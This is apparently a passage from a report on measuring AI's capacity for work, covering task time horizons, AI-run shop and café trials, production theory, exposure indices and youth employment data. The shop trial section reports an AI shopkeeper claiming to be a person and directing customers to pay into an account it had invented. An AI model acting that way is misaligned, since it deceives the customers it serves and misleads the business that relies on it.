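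*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes. This fits the arithmetic above, in which both improvements have large effects on long tasks.

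Progress then seems to have sped up. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. No estimate for GPT-6 Astra had been found by early October.

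METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The original tasks took people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Estimates above 16 hours therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, much as ADeLe's ability levels above 5 do. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, a model from February, is the last one that is reasonably safe to use.

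### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

The people METR hires know little about the project they are given, so the times it measures are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than of someone who knows the work. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced colleague two. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It found similar growth but very different horizons in other areas, such as self-driving cars and agents that operate a computer.

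METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas an office worker often has to find out what the customer wants and satisfy a manager who can't define good work in advance. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

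Another difficulty is that many jobs don't contain any eight-hour tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By the same rule, the job of a clerk who prepares 80 invoices a day, at six minutes each, requires a horizon of only six minutes but very high reliability. The invented system with the eight-hour horizon would get 97% of six-minute tasks right, so it would make about two mistakes a day, and only about one day in eleven would be free of errors. An employer who wants invoices would learn more from the success rate on short tasks than from the 50% horizon.

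### Putting AI in charge of a shop

A few trials have given AI a role with no fixed end. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, which they called Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices, deal with customers and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes and chat with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

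Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but it was much worse at making money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, then went back to offering them within days. Its biggest loss came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid.

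Claudius also claimed for a while to be a person, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius received software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions now required it to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

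Anthropic considered these required checks among the most useful changes. A second AI agent, appointed chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Supervision is of little use if the supervisor tends to make the same mistakes as the worker, which can be a risk when one copy of a model supervises another.

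Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member intervened. It tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a similar machine talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

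In April 2026 Andon Labs went on to open a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. It gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and the use of premises with a three-year lease. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it found someone at the last minute, and that it needed help with the lease and permits. The employees have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

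A café in Stockholm opened the same month under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating, but it was bad at daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the staff to make sandwiches. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites an Andon Labs employee who says Mona forgets old orders because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. A test of single tasks would probably miss this weakness, because each order can look sensible without knowledge of the previous one.

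The financial results are hard to interpret. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, but some of that spending was on setup. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) described Andon Market as reportedly profitable in late April. But Slashdot, relaying a visit by SFGate in September, described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. In between, Luna decided to dismiss an employee, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026).

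None of these trials had a human baseline. Many new shops and cafés run by people lose money in their first months, so a loss alone doesn't show that the AI managed worse than a person would have. A fairer trial would give several human managers and several AI agents the same budget and similar premises. Until someone funds one, the existing trials are most useful for showing failures that single-task tests miss, such as lost memory, repeated mistakes and an inability to say no.

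### The weakest task

Some economists would expect a single failure like Mona's bread orders to matter more than its share of the working day suggests. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of the result is proportional to the product of the qualities of all the tasks,

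V = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n,

where each quality lies between 0 and 1. The result can never be better than the worst task, and a task of quality zero makes everything else worthless. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI and adds that a worker's time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

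Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among five tasks and does each at a quality of 0.8. The product of the five qualities is 0.33. A machine then takes over three of the tasks at the same quality. The worker now has 20 hours for each of the other two, and their quality rises to 0.95. The product becomes 0.46, an increase of about 40%. Even if the machine did its three tasks at a quality of only 0.72, the product would still rise.

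An exposure index that adds up tasks would rate this job as 60% exposed, although in the example the person's remaining work has become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also find that automating several tasks together can be profitable even when automating one alone would not be, so firms may adopt AI in sudden steps even though the technology improves smoothly.

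This theoretical result fits some jobs better than others. For example, a clerk who sorts the post badly doesn't ruin the invoices. Claudius's profits were a sum, so good snack sales could offset some of the losses on metal cubes, though not the loss from giving away all the stock. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans likewise expects bottlenecks to matter more in medicine, management and professional services, and thinks AI may displace people more directly in clerical work. Choosing between adding and multiplying needs the same kind of evidence as choosing how to pool capabilities.

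### Redesigning the job

The O-ring argument treats the list of tasks as given, but firms can change it. Davis notes that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before, and that measuring AI's human-level abilities may therefore be irrelevant to its usefulness. At Andon Market, for example, customers pay by calling Luna from an iPad, so the store needs neither a cashier nor a robot that can work a till.

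In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe one way firms may reorganise. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the three middle steps as a chain, in which each result feeds directly into the next step and the person checks only the draft. A longer chain needs no extra checks, but it is more likely to fail.

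Suppose every check takes ten minutes and catches all errors, and AI gets each step right 90% of the time. The chain of three steps succeeds 73% of the time, so the data scientist needs 1.37 attempts on average and spends about 14 minutes checking. Checking each step separately would take 33 minutes. At 50% success per step, the chain would need eight attempts on average and 80 minutes of checking, compared with 60 minutes for separate checks. The chain requires less checking time once success per step passes about 58%, so a small improvement around that point could change how the firm organises the work, while a larger improvement elsewhere might not.

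Chains can also make it sensible to give AI a step that a person does faster, so judging tasks one at a time can give the wrong answer. If the data scientist could find the data by hand in five minutes, that would be faster than having AI find it and then checking the result, which takes 11 minutes. But finding the data by hand and leaving the other two steps to AI would take 17 minutes in total, three more than the full chain.

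Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining O*NET's tasks with the Eloundou ratings and Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Tasks done with AI tended to sit next to one another in the workflow. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI did less where those tasks were scattered. They compare lecturing, where AI can do most of the preparation in one go, with tutoring, where preparation alternates with questions to the pupil. The evidence supports the theory, but a GPT model supplied the order of the tasks in each occupation, so the result depends on how accurate that order is.

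Firms can also move tasks between jobs. Gans gives the example of a hospital where radiologists classify images and advise other doctors, while technical staff handle quality control. If AI starts reading the images, the hospital could combine advising doctors and supervising the AI in one job, or give each task to a different specialist. Either way, the old radiologist's job would no longer exist. But if no machine could pass an exam for the whole of that job, it would still count under Nilsson's test as a job that AI can't do.

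## Whether the measures agree with each other and with events at work

No exam can show which jobs AI can do, so researchers check exposure indices against one another and against data on who uses AI, what workers produce and who has a job.

### How closely the indices correlate

Indices built for the same kind of AI agree fairly well. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, reports a correlation of 0.83 between a measure of exposure to language models and the older index of Felten and colleagues. But indices for different technologies can rank jobs in nearly opposite orders. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares earlier measures with a new index of exposure to generative AI, based on ratings by several language models. The table also gives each measure's correlation with wages, as reported by the ILO.

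| Earlier measure | Rank correlation with the new index | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne: risk of computerisation | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| Webb: exposure to robots, based on patents | −0.47 | – |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: suitability for machine learning | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| Eloundou and colleagues: exposure to language models | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues: overlap with AI applications | – | 0.54 |

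A government would direct its retraining budget mainly to low-paid workers if it used Frey and Osborne's figures, but to well-paid workers if it used Felten's.

Even scores from the same set of labels can diverge. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares an index of how far AI can assist workers with established measures across 207 occupations. The index has a correlation of 0.85 with the Eloundou score that includes tasks needing extra software, but only 0.21 with the score for a chatbot alone. The paper takes this as evidence that assisting workers and automating their tasks are separate dimensions. That may be true, but the chatbot score isn't a measure of automation, since it also counts tasks that a chatbot only speeds up. The low correlation may just show how much it matters whether a score assumes the extra software.

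### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

Suppose two indices correlate at 0.8 and both follow a bell curve. About 35% of the occupations in the top fifth of one index would then fall outside the top fifth of the other. An occupation at the median of the first index would have roughly a one in three chance of being below the 27th percentile or above the 73rd on the second. Studies of employment often sort occupations into fifths, so the choice of index can change which ones count as highly exposed.

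Much of the overall agreement between indices comes from comparisons of very different jobs. Every index of exposure to language models ranks accountants above roofers, and a few hundred such pairs produce a high correlation even if the indices disagree about accountants and auditors. Agreement therefore tends to be lower among similar jobs. Averaging over broad groups tends to raise it, because errors about single jobs partly cancel out. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.78 between its own index and one from Anthropic across 774 occupations, but 0.87 across 22 job families.

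Cut-offs can also make measures appear to disagree more than they do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to train AI for each job by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves through scored attempts. It compares these ratings with the Eloundou scores for 894 occupations. Firefighters have a chatbot score of only 0.11, but this is just above the median, so a split at the median puts them in the exposed half. Their rating for reinforcement learning is very low. Both scores are low, but a table with only "high" and "low" puts them in opposite categories.

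A high correlation between old and new scores also doesn't measure progress. If AI became twice as useful for every job, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly.

### Execution and evaluation

The economist Li Gan argues in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) that most indices leave out what the person is doing in a task. Execution means producing a first version of something, such as a draft report or a calculation, and evaluation means deciding whether it is right. AI may be able to do parts of both, but Gan expects employers to keep some people for evaluation because someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

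A language model scored all 19,265 O*NET task statements on two rubrics, without seeing the occupation titles. The first rubric measures how far the task is execution rather than evaluation. The second measures whether a leading language model with the usual tools could do the task to a professional standard. Core tasks count double in each occupation's average. Programmers and mathematicians score high on both execution and AI capability. Underwriters and financial examiners also score high on AI capability, but their tasks involve a lot of evaluation.

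Four human coders also scored 200 of the tasks for execution. Their average correlated at 0.81 with the model's scores, although pairs of coders correlated at only 0.52 on average. For every group of three coders, the model's scores predicted the group's average better than the fourth coder's scores did. This is good evidence that the model's scores are near the middle of human opinion, but opinions on individual tasks vary widely.

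The people did not score AI capability, so Gan checks that rubric against other measures. Among white-collar occupations, which he calls cognitive, the capability score correlates at 0.80 with the Eloundou exposure scores from early 2023. The new scores reflect AI in 2026, so the ranking of these jobs seems to have changed little in three years, even though AI improved greatly. But language models supplied both sets of ratings, so the two sets may share some mistakes.

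The capability score agrees less well with how people use Claude. The correlation is 0.60 across all matched occupations and 0.48 among the white-collar ones. A drop is expected because the white-collar group excludes the easy comparisons with other kinds of work.

Gan then compared the scores with employment since 2012 in 323 white-collar occupation groups. The table shows how many percentage points more slowly employment grew each year in groups that scored 10 points higher on execution or on Eloundou exposure. Each estimate controls for the other score and for how routine the work is.

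| Period | Execution | Eloundou exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 2016–2019 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Execution-heavy jobs were already growing more slowly than other jobs a decade before ChatGPT. Gan finds no break after 2022, though his test could have detected only a large one. The pattern for Eloundou exposure was steeper after 2022 than during the pandemic, but not significantly steeper than in 2016–2019.

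Most of the difference lies between broad families of jobs. Office support shrank while health care and management grew, which could reflect an ageing population or older software as easily as AI. When Gan compares jobs within the same family from 2019 to 2025, the estimate for execution falls by about 80% and is no longer statistically significant. O*NET's ratings of activities such as inspecting and coaching also predict employment better than the new execution score does.

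One result fits the idea that AI affects jobs more when the work is mostly execution. From 2022 to 2025, employment fell by an average of 4.6% in jobs with both high Claude use and high execution, but grew by 3.4% to 6.9% in the other three combinations of use and execution. However, the evidence that the two factors reinforce each other, rather than just add up, is not significant. Wages fit the idea less clearly, because average pay rose faster in execution-heavy jobs. The lowest-paid workers may have left first, which would raise the average even if nobody got a raise.

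### The 19% gap for young workers

The strongest evidence of a change among young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyses records from the American payroll company ADP. The August 2026 update follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and ranks occupations mainly by GPT-4's version of the Eloundou β score.

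Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The gap is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%.

This is how far young workers' employment fell short of where it would have been if it had matched the growth in less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost a job. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap for experienced workers. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, so the data don't show widespread job losses.

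Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures, including the Felten index and Microsoft's applicability score. In each case, young workers' employment fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) also cites agreement across five exposure measures as support for its findings. These checks rule out a quirk of one index as the explanation for the results. They are weaker evidence against other causes, because if all five indices give office jobs high scores, they will all pick up anything else that has affected those jobs.

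The Stanford team also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in jobs where Claude mostly automates tasks, but not in jobs where it mostly assists people. This pattern is more specific to AI than the general exposure results, although Claude's users are not representative of all workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) found that adjusting for the mix of occupations in the workforce shrank estimates based on AI users by 42% to 93%.

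Two other checks make the 19% figure look less reliable. Young workers' employment fell 18 points further behind in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points. The adjustment may remove a real effect of AI, which is good at the kind of knowledge taught in formal education, or it may remove the effect of a separate problem in the graduate job market. A large national survey shows a gap of about 2 points for 2022–2024, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) attributes part of the difference to revised survey weights. The paper presents its results as descriptive, without claiming that AI caused the gap.

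Wu, by contrast, finds no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. Both results can be true, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop isn't unemployed, yet there is one fewer young programmer. Researchers don't need an exposure index to count unemployed graduates, so they avoid having to choose one, but the count doesn't show which jobs employers have stopped hiring for.

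Unemployment has still risen over three years for both young graduates and young people without a degree, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. The institute concludes that AI is probably not the main cause, since people without degrees are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that researchers have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. It uses an index of exposure to generative AI and measures remote work by how many advertisements for each occupation offer it. According to Gan's summary, when both measures are in the same analysis, the estimated effect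 of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero, while the effect of remote work remains.

A plausible reason for this is that managers may find it harder to train a beginner they rarely see. The timing also fits. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis that also linked young graduates' unemployment to remote work and not to AI.

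In the payroll data, however, adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the Stanford team's estimate only from 18 points to 15. Young workers also did worse in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results conflict because of differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and defined juniors by role, whereas the payroll study defined them by age.

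The dispute is hard to settle statistically. If AI exposure and remote work correlated at 0.8, including both in one analysis would make the margin of error for each about 1.7 times as wide. Small differences between datasets could then shift the apparent effect from one to the other. Remote work seems to explain well why the decline began in 2022, but less well why the gap in the payroll data has kept growing through mid-2026. Data on which firms adopted AI, and when, would help more than another exposure index.

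### More code than software

Measures that count tasks can also be misleading about output. AI may greatly speed up one part of a job while the finished product arrives only slightly sooner, because the other parts take as long as before.

Suppose AI helps programmers write code but doesn't help with the rest of the work behind a software release. If coding takes a share s of that work and becomes k times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of

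1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If coding is 40% of the work and becomes three times as fast, releases rise by about 36%. Even if coding took no time, they would rise by only 67%. The gain would be smaller if some of the extra code were trial and error or fixes for AI's mistakes.

Checking is one task that can delay the others. In Gan's example, a program can check a share m of all drafts, and people have time to check a share v of the remainder. The total share checked is m + (1 − m)·v. With m at 20% and v at 50%, it is 60%. If AI doubles the number of drafts and nobody hires more reviewers, v falls to 25% and the total share checked falls to 40%. Gan also looked at the machine-learning conference ICLR, where the number of reviewed papers grew from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The conference kept about four reviews per paper, partly by requiring authors to review, but the average review has become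 shorter since 2022.

An index that adds up exposed tasks would count the gain in coding but not the delay in checking. It could be right about each task's exposure and still greatly overstate how much more software a company will ship. The number of releases is also an incomplete measure of value, because people may not download the extra programs. To predict output, an index would need to include how long each task takes and which tasks have to wait for others.

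### New tasks, adoption and employment

A measure might be said to work if it predicts which new tasks AI can do, which workers will adopt AI, or whose employment will change. The table shows which kinds of measure researchers have tested on each of these predictions. A dash means that no such test had been found by early October 2026.

| Kind of measure | Success on new tasks | Adoption | Employment |
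|---|---|---|---|
| Test items graded by demand (ADeLe) | Tested on unfamiliar benchmarks | – | – |
| Cambridge suitability scores | Simulated systems only | – | – |
| OECD capability ratings and gap index | – | – | – |
| Exposure ratings (Eloundou, Felten) | – | Tested | Tested |
| Records of AI use | – | Record it directly | Tested |
| Samples of paid work | Measure success on the sample | – | – |

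ADeLe has the best evidence that it can predict performance on new tasks. Its demand levels predicted whether models would answer correctly on benchmarks left out of training, though less well for the strongest model. Samples of paid work measure success directly, but it isn't clear how well a win rate on GDPval predicts performance outside its 44 occupations.

Exposure ratings predict adoption moderately well. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou scores and Anthropic's observed exposure across 756 occupations, and up to 0.69 for its own index. The first correlation is partly due to Anthropic using the Eloundou ratings to decide which tasks can count. *Nine Raters, One Index* provides a more independent test, using data on who uses AI at work. Its index predicted use, and adding measures designed for earlier technologies barely improved the prediction.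 For whole industries, past adoption may predict current adoption even better. Gan found a correlation of 0.89 across 19 sectors between the share of firms using AI in 2017 and the share using it in 2025–26.

Employment is the hardest outcome to predict because it depends on much more than AI's abilities. The number of workers a firm needs is its output divided by the output per worker. Ten clerks who each prepare 80 invoices a day can handle 800. If AI raises each clerk's output to 120, the firm needs about seven clerks for the same 800 invoices. But if lower costs bring in enough customers for 1,200 invoices, it still needs ten. An index that correctly identified invoicing as a task AI can speed up would be right in both cases, so a lack of job losses doesn't refute a measure of capability. Slow adoption doesn't refute it either, since a firm may lack the money, legal permission or staff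 to use a system that works.

Job losses don't confirm a measure of capability either. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work although nobody built a machine to repair typewriters. Jobs with high Eloundou scores were already growing more slowly in 2012–2016, before the language models that the scores describe existed. A measure of capability has to be judged on tasks that AI has attempted. Anthropic's observed exposure should also be tested against employment data, because Anthropic presents it as a measure of displacement risk.
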